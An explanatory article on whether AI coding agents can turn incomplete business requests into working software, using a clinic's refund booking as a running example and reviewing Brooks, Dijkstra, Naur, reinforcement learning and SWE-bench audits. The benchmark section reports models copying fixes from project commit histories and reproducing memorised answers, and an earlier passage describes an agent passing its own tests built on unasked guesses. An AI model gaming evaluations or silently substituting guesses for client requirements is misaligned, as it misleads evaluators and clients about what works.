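# Will AI coding agents close the gap between business requirements and working software?

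## From a business request to working software

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps, with little or no human help. Such agents came into wide use during 2025. According to Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer on AI coding tools, some firms now claim that their people no longer write any code by hand. Besides writing code, someone has to find out what the client needs, decide how the program should behave, connect it to the client's existing systems and check the result. Engineers, researchers and the companies that sell agents disagree about how much of this work agents can take over.

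A requirement is something the software must do, or a limit it must stay within, because the client needs it. Businesses asking for software usually state only a few of their requirements, in ordinary language, and people supply the rest along the way. The gap between business requirements and working software is the work needed to get from the first request to a program the client can rely on.

Take a small case. A clinic asks a software engineer for online booking "with refunds for cancellations".

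### What the clinic's request leaves open

Anyone at the clinic would understand the phrase, but a programmer would have to stop almost at once because several quite different programs fit it.

| Open point | Answers that fit the request | Who normally settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which cancellations earn a refund | All of them; only those made a day ahead; visits the clinic itself calls off; perhaps even no-shows | The clinic's manager, within whatever consumer law applies |
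| How much the patient gets back | The whole fee; the fee less a charge; credit towards another visit | The manager, with the bookkeeper |
| Who approves the refund | Nobody, because the software pays at once; the receptionist; the manager above a certain sum | The manager, after talking to the front desk |
| What the payment system allows | This depends on the provider's rules about timing, fees and part refunds | The engineer, who reads the provider's documentation and takes the consequences back to the manager |
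| What happens when a refund fails | The software tries again; it alerts the staff; it emails the patient | The engineer proposes, the manager chooses, and the receptionist usually ends up with the manual part |
| Where the appointments live | A new calendar; the appointment system the clinic already has | The engineer, with the firm that supplies the existing system |

Most of these points are for the clinic to decide. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference work on generally accepted practice in software engineering, treats the client's side as experts in policies and processes and the engineers as experts in technology. Besides the paying client, it counts users, support staff, regulators and even people whom a successful project would harm as stakeholders. When stakeholders' wishes conflict, it advises that engineers usually should not settle the matter alone.

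The payment row is the awkward one because neither side can settle it alone. Suppose the clinic takes payments through the payment company Stripe. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a business can refund all or part of a payment, but Stripe does not return the original processing fee. Refunds come out of the business's available balance. If the balance is too low, card refunds stay pending and refunds for other payment types fail. If the patient's bank can't process a refund, the money goes back to the clinic's balance, which Stripe warns can take up to 30 days from the request. The manager has probably never thought about any of this, but the clinic has to decide whether to absorb the lost fee and who rings the patient if a refund is returned three weeks later.

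### How people get from the request to the software

Engineers draw out requirements, a process called elicitation, by interviewing people, running workshops, showing rough prototypes and watching the work as it happens. Watching matters because people leave out what is too familiar to mention. Suppose an engineer at the clinic's front desk sees the receptionist move a patient from Tuesday to Thursday by cancelling the first appointment and making a new one. The receptionist doesn't think of this as a cancellation, so never mentioned it. Software that refunds every cancellation would refund and recharge each patient who changes the day, and the clinic would lose a processing fee every time.

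It also helps to ask why. Clients often request a solution without describing the problem behind it, and the IEEE Computer Society recommends asking why repeatedly until the real problem comes out. The clinic's problem might be that empty slots cost it money, and the manager may hope refunds will persuade patients to cancel early enough for someone else to take the slot. If so, refunding a patient who cancels ten minutes before the appointment would not serve that purpose.

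Clarification means asking the client about a particular missing or ambiguous point. Researchers have long known that it is needed. *SpecFirst* (2026), a paper about using an AI model to recover requirements from a running program, sums up the research as showing that written requirements regularly omit behaviour, contain ambiguities and conflict with one another, so the standard remedy is to elicit requirements through interaction.

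The answers then go into a specification, a written statement of requirements precise enough to build and test against. One common form describes a situation, an event and the result. The clinic's specification might say, "Given that a patient has paid $60 for an appointment at 10:00 on Thursday, when the patient cancels before 10:00 on Wednesday, then the system returns $60 to the patient's card and frees the slot." This wording removes most of the ambiguity but, as the IEEE Computer Society points out, does much less to prevent omissions, because precise scenarios can still leave out the patient who reschedules.

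The next step, design, raises new questions. A refund record that can hold only "yes" or "no" works until a bank sends money back in the third week. So the designer gives each refund a status (requested, pending, paid or failed). The designer also adds a screen that nobody asked for but the clinic needs, where the receptionist can see the failed refunds.

A programmer then writes the code and usually submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared codebase. The new code also has to work with the existing systems. Patients will still book by phone, and if the receptionist enters those bookings in the old appointment system while the web page keeps a separate calendar, two people could be booked into the same slot. Defects in the connections between systems are common in complex software, so teams test those connections directly. They also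 rerun older tests after each change to check that existing features still work.

Checking the result involves both verification, which tests whether the software meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether the specification is what the client needs. If the specification requires a refund for every cancellation and the software issues them correctly, it passes verification, but the clinic still loses a fee whenever a patient moves an appointment. Only validation would catch that problem. The manager can do it early, by reading the scenarios or clicking through a prototype, or late and at greater expense, after a month of use.

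The last step is the client's acceptance test, which checks that the delivered software behaves as the client required. End users normally run the test or help to run it. The receptionist books a visit, cancels it, moves another, and looks at what happens to the money.

Few projects go through these steps strictly in order. Many teams build in short cycles and work out each requirement just before they build it, so the list of requirements is not complete until the project ends. Early mistakes still cost the most, because one requirement generally leads to many design decisions, and each of those to many decisions in the code. A misunderstanding in the first conversation with the clinic can spread through the whole program before anyone notices.

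### What a coding agent does

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark paper, defines a coding agent as a system that reads a requirement, explores and edits a workspace, runs what it has written and decides what to try next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop behind this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives a prompt containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools. It produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the prompt, and the model responds again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation grows too long for the model to process, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

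Given the clinic's existing code and one-line request, such an agent reads the files that deal with appointments and payments, plans the change, edits the files and runs the program. It then writes and runs tests, reads the error messages, revises the code and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* reduces this cycle to three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that this message usually answers the request but may be a question.

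After reading the files, the agent could stop and ask the manager which cancellations count, but nothing in the loop requires it to. It could instead assume that every cancellation gets a full refund, write code and tests based on that assumption, and finish with all the tests passing. Those tests would only check the code against the agent's guess, which no one at the clinic has seen.

For this reason, researchers usually grade agents with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. If the clinic requires 24 hours' notice and a hidden test cancels an appointment with 23, the guess fails. Such a test measures something useful only if the agent could have learned the rule from the code, a document or someone it could ask.

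The strongest agents of late 2026 routinely carry out large, well-described jobs on their own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) report for the AI evaluator METR that public models are improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models helped its engineers through software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. The software developer Simon Willison goes further in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), writing that Fable 5.2 can build any software you can "imagine and then clearly describe".

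### Three standards for closing the gap

People who say that agents have closed the gap, or never will, may have any of three standards in mind.

Sometimes a coding agent builds to a complete specification. Someone has already talked to the manager, watched the front desk, read the payment company's rules and written everything down. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) includes a condition like this, in which the user describes the entire target at the start and the agent delivers it in one session. Building a large system this way is demanding, but the people who wrote the specification have already found out what the business needs and done much of the design.

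A harder standard is building from an incomplete request, close to the clinic's own sentence, so that the agent has to discover what is missing by asking or investigating. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests this with a simulated client, an AI model that has the full requirements and answers the agent's questions. Another model checks each answer for accuracy and scope before the agent receives it. The agent may look around the workspace but may not start building until it has finished asking. This set-up favours the agent, because the agent is told to clarify the critical details and the client knows all the answers. The clinic's manager, by contrast, has never decided what should happen to a bounced refund, and might not see why it matters until someone explains.

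Requests that grow over time fall somewhere in between. In another condition of *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, the user starts with one request and adds others as the work proceeds, but the final requirements and acceptance checks are the same as when the user states everything upfront. This allows a clean comparison of how well agents extend their own earlier work. However, the user volunteers each new requirement, so an agent could do well here and still be poor at discovering requirements the user hasn't stated.

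The most demanding standard is running the whole process without an engineer. The clinic's manager talks to an agent, which produces software that works and keeps working. No person reviews the pull request or knows that refunds can bounce and two calendars will collide, and no one technical is available when payments stop on a Saturday. According to a Gradient Institute explainer, software in real use needs more than code. It has to be secure, hold up under load, comply with the rules, show its faults when it breaks, make sense to people who did not write it, and have someone accountable for it. The same explainer grants that AI could already do all the work on small, low-risk projects, such as a simple website, with little or no supervision. Whether agents can meet this standard therefore depends heavily on the stakes, which are much higher for a clinic that holds health records and takes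 card payments than for a simple website.

There is less evidence on unsupervised work, and it is often indirect. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Because Epoch's business is research, this is better evidence about unsupervised professional work in general than about delivering software to clients.

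Much of the public disagreement comes from mixing these standards. Four weeks before Willison's post, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) stated that models still "struggle to infer user intent, respect unstated constraints" and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes, so people have to step in. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin and was introducing a new benchmark, which gave it some reason to stress what is unsolved. Fable 5.2 also came out between the two statements, so a newer model may account for part of the difference. Still, the statements are compatible, because Willison is talking about software that someone has clearly described and Cognition about what users leave unsaid. Willison has also maintained software for years and knows what a clear description has to contain. The clinic's manager does not, and for the clinic most of the gap lies in getting to that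 description.

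## Arguments for and against full automation

Full automation would mean running the whole process without an engineer. Most arguments against it predate coding agents. The computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra, Peter Naur and Frederick Brooks made them between the late 1970s and 1986 while writing about programming in general, and today's sceptics still use them. Supporters rely more on what agents can already do and on how AI companies train them.

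### Brooks on how much faster coding can help

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) distinguished two kinds of difficulty in making software. Essential difficulty lies in designing the interlocking data, rules and functions, which have to be right whatever language the programmer uses. An example is deciding when a clinic owes a refund. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as an awkward language or a slow computer, and includes getting the punctuation of the code right.

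Brooks reasoned that engineers already spend most of their time on essential work and that better tools mainly speed up the accidental part. He concluded that no single tool would make them ten times as productive within a decade. A tenfold gain would require accidental work to fill at least nine-tenths of their time and the tool to remove all of it.

The arithmetic takes one line. Call the accidental share of the work *a*, and suppose a tool makes that share *s* times faster. Then:

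speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If a 100-hour project has 60 hours of accidental work and an agent does that work ten times faster, the project takes 46 hours: 6 accidental and 40 essential. That is a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even if the agent did the accidental work instantly, the 40 essential hours would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 2.5 times.

Bennett (2026), who builds web applications, estimates a smaller maximum speedup in *Let's talk about LLMs*. The estimate uses a rule of thumb from another of Brooks's books, that coding is one-sixth of a software task. If so, instant coding would make the whole task only 1.2 times faster.

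Dan Luu, a programmer, objects that nobody can know the accidental share in advance. When tools are bad enough, people never attempt certain jobs, so estimates leave out the accidental work in those jobs. *Against essential and accidental complexity* (Luu, 2020) recalls that the 5,000 people building Windows 2000, a decade after Brooks wrote, could merge only about 100 changes into the shared code on a good day because their tools for combining code were so poor. Luu puts the essential part of one recent data-analysis job at no more than 1%, which would raise the ceiling from 2.5 times to 100. But in that job Luu was mostly answering Luu's own questions, so nobody had to find out what a client meant, which is much of the work for the clinic.

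The weaker point in using Brooks to argue against agents is the assumption that tools cannot help with essential work at all. That assumption fitted the tools he examined, which helped programmers express a design they already had. He dismissed AI on the same ground, because the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it". Coding agents now generate ordinary programs from a statement of the problem, which Brooks doubted computers could do. In his time, computers already did this for sorting, where a few parameters describe the whole problem and experts have rules for choosing a method, but he wrote that it was hard even to imagine how that success could spread.

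Suppose, then, that agents also help to decide what to say, and make the essential part *e* times faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − a)/e + a/s)

| Accidental share | Accidental work | Essential work | Gain on the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 times faster | Takes 25% longer | 1.8 times |
| 60% | 10 times faster | Unchanged | 2.2 times |
| 60% | Instant | Unchanged | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 3.8 times |
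| 60% | 10 times faster | 4 times faster | 6.3 times |
| 60% | 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times |

Doubling the speed of the essential work would save more time here than making the accidental work instant. A smaller gain from automation is also realistic. *The Specification Paradox* (2026), a paper on requirements in the age of AI, warns that the effort of understanding, validating and maintaining generated code may offset part of the gain.

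Brooks's text is compatible with the faster rows. He listed rapid prototyping and the refinement of requirements among the promising attacks on essential difficulty, and thought that disciplined work on all such innovations together should yield a tenfold improvement. He gave no proof that only people could do that work, though several recent papers more or less assume it. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026), a thematic analysis, lists understanding users' needs and negotiating trade-offs as complexity that AI does not remove. That complexity will exist whoever deals with it, but that doesn't mean an agent can't deal with it.

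The formula also can't show whether full automation is possible, because a team could become ten times faster and still need an engineer for one hour in every project.

### Dijkstra and the sufficiently detailed specification

Programming demands precision, and in the late 1970s Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that ordinary language makes it easy to write statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious", whereas formal notation has simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense. Giving instructions in English would therefore make the machine's job much harder without making the human's easier. He suspected that machines that accepted such instructions would be as hard to build as to use. Companies have now built them, so the remaining question is how hard they are to use.

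Gonzalez (2026) argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* that writing specifications for agents doesn't remove the hard part of programming. To get reliable software from an agent, the client must describe it precisely, and a description that precise reads like code and takes as much thought to write.

The example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing coding agents. OpenAI published its specification and invited people to have an agent build the program from it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that the specification contains lists of database fields, formulas for retrying failed jobs, and passages that are almost code, and that it is already one-sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build the program in Haskell, a less common language. The result had several bugs, and even after these were fixed, it made no progress on the trivial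 task of creating an empty code repository.

That was one attempt with the models of early 2026, so it is weak evidence about reliability now. The one-sixth figure can also support either side of the argument, because the agent was left to write the other five-sixths of the text.

The best answer to the general claim comes from Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal specification. Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* treats a specification as the set of all programs that satisfy it, and code as one member of that set. Adding detail makes the set smaller, and the client can stop once any reasonable program in it would do. Someone who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres, and would accept any tool that does so, has given a sufficient specification in one sentence.

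Some requirements are preferences that a client will drop at the right price. Brooks writes that in the 1960s companies refused ready-made payroll software because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s they were buying it in large numbers, although neither the packages nor the companies' needs had changed much. Computers had become so cheap that custom software looked expensive beside them, so firms changed their payroll procedures to fit the package.

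The clinic could drop some of its own requirements, perhaps the look of the booking page, but it has to care whether patients get their money back. Wayne agrees with Gonzalez on who should write the specification. Tests are specifications too, and Wayne thinks that people who don't program can't put their wishes into formal notations, and that Cucumber, a tool meant to let business people do so, failed. An agent might avoid this problem by translating the manager's ordinary sentences into tests, but the manager would still have to notice any mistakes in the translation.

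Supporters add that specifications can leave out much of the detail because models know a great deal about the world. CodeSpeak, whose product generates programs from plain-English descriptions, argues in *Spec-Driven Code Evolution* that much code spells out details that go without saying for people, and that language models can now supply them, so clients needn't specify them. A model trained on text about thousands of booking systems can guess that a clinic needs a record of each refund and that a patient shouldn't see another patient's appointments. In 2025 Alex Gu of MIT told Brodsky, for IBM's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, that AI systems needed to get better at inferring what users want. His example, that a business's website probably has to be sturdier than one made for fun, takes only general knowledge to work out.

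General knowledge is not enough for the refund rule, because it yields only the usual rule and clinics differ. The agent has to recognise that it should ask about this detail. Fowler (2026) points out in *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* that programmers have always filled gaps too, but a person made each decision and a colleague could plausibly review it. An agent can fill thousands of gaps in seconds, and nobody will look at most of them individually, even though some will turn out to matter.

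### Naur and the knowledge in programmers' heads

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which Naur called their theory. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is built that way, and see how a new demand fits in. Naur held that good changes to a program depend on this theory and that nobody can write it down in full, so even a perfect specification would not be enough. He compared seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does to recognising a face or a tune, which no list of rules can capture. He concluded that people who have only the code and the documents cannot recover the original theory, and that the program will decay as they change it.

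He supported this with the case of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The original group gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, the second group still proposed patches that ignored facilities the documents discussed at length and would have ruined the design. The original programmers spotted each of these at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without such help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

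The newcomers were skilled and motivated, and they had better documentation than most agents get. But Naur describes only one case, which involved people rather than agents, and he reports no measurements.

Some writers apply the argument to AI without qualification. *naur vs llms* calls it impossible for a language model to have a theory in this sense, because models learn from the output of other people's work without doing the work themselves. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, replies that anyone can watch agents build one. Their logs show them guessing how a system works, testing the guess and revising it, and sometimes they find the cause of a bug before Goedecke does. Goedecke's *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* says it is not credible that anything could debug a million lines of code without a theory. Goedecke also holds that companies revive abandoned programs all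 the time. *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) accepts this but answers that the new team has built its own theory and that the original programmers' thinking is still lost. This hardly matters for the clinic, because the manager needs whoever changes the software next to have a correct theory, even if it isn't the original one.

Memory is the more practical problem. Goedecke notes that agents have to rebuild their theory every time they start, with only documents to help. *Code Digital Twin* (2025) adds that in large business systems, the reasons behind design choices are often held in developers' experience or informal notes, where language models cannot reliably find them. Goedecke still relies on a personal theory to judge what agents produce. By Goedecke's estimate, 80% of it clashes with that theory and gets rejected or sent back, and about half of the rest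 goes into a pull request. Goedecke was writing when GPT-5.4 was in use, and several stronger models have come out since.

Agents can write some of what they learn into the program. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes agents running small throwaway programs, called probes, to find out how something behaves, then keeping the answer as code that a computer can recheck later. In a collection of 29,260 agent sessions, about a quarter of the lines of code belonged to probes. An agent working for the clinic could send a trial refund through the payment company's test system, observe the result, and write a test that fails if the behaviour changes. It could not use a probe to find out why the manager chose 24 hours' notice instead of 48.

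Naur advised discarding a program once its original programmers had left and letting a new team write another. That has usually been too expensive to be practical, but agents make it cheap. However, old code also contains lessons that nobody wrote down. Fowler imagines an agent rebuilding a service and leaving out an odd-looking database instruction. Someone had added it three years earlier after discovering that certain data made the system very slow, and without it the slowdown returns.

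### Clients who find out what they want by looking

The requirements-engineering argument against full automation is that turning a client's opening request straight into finished software will probably produce the wrong software. Brooks wrote that "the clients do not know what they want", and that they usually don't know which questions need answers. He thought it impossible for them to specify a modern product exactly before trying some versions of it, even with engineers helping.

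Dave Thomas, a programmer who helped write the 2001 Agile Manifesto, further concludes that clients need developers. Thomas (2025) argues in *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* that people at every stage of a project describe what they want inaccurately, and that small errors grow as each stage elaborates the last. In his account, the 1990s projects that succeeded did so because their teams ignored plainly wrong instructions, talked to each other and adjusted. He says good developers use experience and conversation to turn vague ideas into something useful. If companies replace them with agents, he expects a return to the "poor software and unmet needs" of the 1990s. He does not think having the agents write the tests as well would solve the problem.

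Supporters have three answers. The simplest is that agents can ask questions too. If engineers discover requirements mostly through conversation, agents could do this work, and they can talk at any hour without getting bored. But they need to know what to ask. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes the questions a language model improvises as repetitive and likely to miss requirements that the client takes for granted. Experienced analysts follow a mental structure built up over many interviews, and the paper proposes giving the model a similar structure from which to choose its questions. If that works, researchers can copy the analysts' skill. Clients would still have no answer ready for some questions, as with the clinic's manager and the bounced refunds.

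The second answer to the sceptics is that agents make prototyping faster. If the sceptics are right that clients learn what they want by trying versions, and agents can produce a version in an afternoon, clients will learn sooner and more often. The clinic's manager could click through three refund screens on Monday and reject two. Here agents speed up essential work in the way Brooks recommended.

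But he also said that a prototype typically handles the main tasks and ignores exceptions and invalid input. A demonstration would show the refund going through, and the manager would learn about bounced refunds when the first one bounced. Fowler makes the related point that a logically correct function can be useless in practice if it takes eleven seconds. Prototypes therefore work best for requirements a client can see. They also take up the manager's time, which agents don't reduce.

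Finally, supporters say that sceptics compare agents with an ideal engineer. Thomas himself cites a 1995 report by the Standish Group, a research firm, which found that almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and on budget. *From Chat to Interview* notes that interviews between people also suffer from bias and misunderstanding. Gonzalez unintentionally provides another example. People wrote most implementations of YAML, a widely used format for settings files, and most implementations fail to follow its specification fully, although it is extremely detailed and comes with a set of tests. If a human team would also have misread the clinic's requirements, an agent that misreads them equally often at a hundredth of the price is a good bargain.

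This is a strong reply to anyone who says agents must be perfect. It works less well against Thomas, because the 1995 figures come from projects whose managers tried to fix everything in documents at the start, which is what Thomas fears companies will do with agents. The price of a project is also only part of its cost. A clinic that cancels a project loses what it paid, but software that goes live and refunds the wrong people unnoticed keeps losing the clinic money. A fair comparison would include how many mistakes remain once the software is in use and how quickly someone notices them.

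### Training on whatever a computer can check

Another argument for full automation is based on how agents improve. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps behind the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. If Wei is right and engineers keep finding ways to check more of software work, agents will eventually do nearly all of it.

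Software suits reinforcement learning unusually well. According to *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, an agent's actions take few resources and have immediate consequences, and programmers already have test runners and other tools that can judge the result. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, write that reinforcement learning has driven most of the recent gains in coding agents but is limited by a shortage of tasks with reliable tests. They built an automatic pipeline that collects such tasks from real projects. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, released 45,320 ready-to-run training environments. The company Mechanize builds environments that grade agents on adding features, reorganising code or tracking down faults, and supplies them to AI labs.

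The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quoted in August 2026, describes how AI wrote a million-line program and refined it over a couple of months until it ran reliably on millions of developers' machines. The AI had an older version in another language to compare against. Dix thinks pointing this out undersells the achievement. He may be right, but the older version already defined what the program should do, and the clinic has no such version.

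Mechanize's founders concede the same obstacle in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). Without a way to grade certain parts of an AI's work, they write, nobody can know whether it can act as a fully independent engineer. The most difficult of these parts is arriving at a complete and consistent specification, which Brooks called the hardest part of the job. For example, no test can confirm that 24 hours was the right limit for this clinic.

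Researchers can extend the range of skills that can be scored. *SWE-Clar* uses simulated clients to grade how well agents ask questions, which is possible because the experimenters know which requirements they withheld. The same method could train agents to ask, but it would teach them to get answers from a client who already has them. Whether the clinic is content with its software after six months is a much worse training signal, because it arrives late, comes only once per project, and depends on many things besides the code. The verifier's law therefore gives a good reason to expect agents to master building from a complete specification, but it applies to discovering what a real client needs only to the extent that someone can score that discovery.

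### What each side should expect to see

Both camps can make their claims specific enough to fail.

| Where to look | If the sceptics are right | If the supporters are right |
|---|---|---|
| Finished software per engineer | It levels off at two or three times the old rate, however fast agents write code | It keeps climbing as agents take on requirements and design |
| The same task with a full and a partial description | Better models do little to close the difference in results | The difference shrinks, because agents ask about or work out what is missing |
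| When requirements surface | Many still appear only once the software is in use | Questions and prototypes bring most of them out in the first days |
| Programs that only agents have changed for a long time | Patches pile up and each change gets harder | Later changes cost about the same as early ones |
| Rebuilding a working program from its specification and tests | The new version loses lessons stored in the old code | Teams delete and rebuild parts routinely |
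| Clients without technical training | They do much worse than programmers using the same agent | They do almost as well |

Researchers can already run some of these tests, using session logs to see when users add requirements and company records to see whether more code leads to more finished software or just to a longer queue for review. The rebuilding test has no positive result yet. As of August 2026, Fowler, who favours the idea, had not seen any substantial system that could reliably regenerate arbitrary parts of itself without losing something important.

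Higher scores on completely specified tasks favour neither side, because Brooks and Wei would both expect them. A tenfold rise in finished software per engineer would refute Bennett, who says that accepting Brooks commits him to ruling it out. A threefold rise would refute only the stronger claim that essential work fills most of an engineer's day and that agents can't speed it up. Even a tenfold rise would not refute Thomas's claim, since engineers might still be the ones turning vague ideas into useful ones. Refuting that claim would require people like the clinic's manager to commission software from agents on their own, and that software to be still in use and still correct a year later.

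## Coding benchmarks and what a passing score shows

Most published scores for coding agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. The best known belong to the SWE-bench (software engineering) family, and companies have often quoted scores on them when releasing a new model. These benchmarks mostly test building to a complete specification, the least demanding of the three standards, inside existing programs.

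### How SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro work

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. When someone reports a problem with one of these projects, in a post called an issue, a developer fixes the code and often adds tests for the fix. Each SWE-bench task gives the agent the text of an issue and the repository, meaning all the project's files as they were just before the fix. The agent has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to those files.

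Hidden tests then grade the patch. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after a correct fix, so failing one means the patch broke something that used to work. The patch must pass every test.

Many of the original tasks were unfair because their tests rejected correct fixes or the issue could mean several things. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people judging each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that most of these are small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Bug fixes make up 87%, and nearly half the tasks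 come from one project, the web framework Django. The selection also favours clearly written issues with one unambiguous solution, such as a report that the clinic's booking page crashes on 29 February, over vague requests such as "refunds for cancellations".

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, is a harder successor to SWE-bench. It leaves out trivial edits, and the average reference solution (the change the project's own developers made) is 107 lines across four files. Scale AI published 731 of the 1,865 tasks and kept 858 private to check later whether models had merely learned the public ones. The other 276 come from private code it bought from start-ups.

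Each Pro task gives the agent much more than an issue. People wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements, and supplied the names of any functions the hidden tests call. They worked from the discussions around the original change, the reference solution and the tests. Deng and colleagues state that they measured how well models carry out a change when given significant detail, not how well they resolve ambiguity. They also note that in practice such details usually come out in long exchanges between users, contributors and the maintainers who decide which changes to accept.

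On SWE-bench Pro, people had already clarified the requirements before the agent started. They could also read the finished software and write down what it did, which the clinic's engineer cannot do.

### The rise from 23% to 80%, and the audit

In September 2025 the best model on Pro's public tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6%. Scores were much lower on the private tasks, which use start-ups' code. GPT-5 fell from 41.8% to 15.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 42.7% to 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of navigating company code. The models may also have been trained on some of the public projects, and the scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

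The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The starting figure is lower than the 43.6% in Deng and colleagues' paper, possibly because the harness was different. Scores can vary widely between harnesses. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, while its maker reported 57.6% using another harness. A rise from 43.6% to 80.3% would still be large.

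OpenAI then audited the 731 tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents examined each flagged task several times. They had the whole repository, so they could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved apparent ambiguities. A researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its earlier advice to use SWE-bench Pro. It did not examine the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

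The faults fell into four main kinds, which are easy to picture at the clinic.

| Fault | What it would look like at the clinic | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The test looks for a function named `issue_refund`, a name that appears nowhere in the request | Software that works fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The test expects no refund within 24 hours of the visit, but the request never mentions notice | A reasonable guess fails |
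| Low-coverage tests | The test checks only that one refund reaches the patient's card | Software that also refunds no-shows passes |
| Misleading prompt | The request says 24 hours and the test expects 48 | Software that follows the request fails |

In a task from the OpenLibrary project, a misleading prompt asked for one space while the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

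OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome these findings. As The Decoder notes, its agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The 731 tasks are public, though, so anyone can check them.

Broken tasks can raise or lower a score, so the audit doesn't show that 80.3% is too high. If exactly 30% of the tasks are broken, the worst case is that the best agent passed all of them and earned its other 50.3 points on sound tasks, a pass rate of 50.3/70, or about 72%. At best, it passed every sound task. So the best agent solved at least about 72% of the sound tasks, provided it worked out the answers itself.

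The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because, The Decoder reports, some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of its past changes. Models can also remember answers from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks had hidden tests that required a new option, `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. OpenAI found memorised material in every leading model it examined, but much less on Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Copying and memory have probably raised Pro scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

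### Broken tasks as incomplete requests

Underspecified prompts and overly strict tests make a coding benchmark unfair, but they are normal in client work because what clients ask for differs from what they will accept.

OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified includes a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The project's developers had repaired three separate faults in one function with a single change. The task description mentions only one of the faults, but the hidden tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. The clinic's engineer would be in the same position if the manager asked for refunds but forgot to mention patients who reschedule.

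Such cases were common among the tasks that were hard for models. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% eight months earlier. In 18.8% of the 138 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description, and in 35.5% they required particular implementation details.

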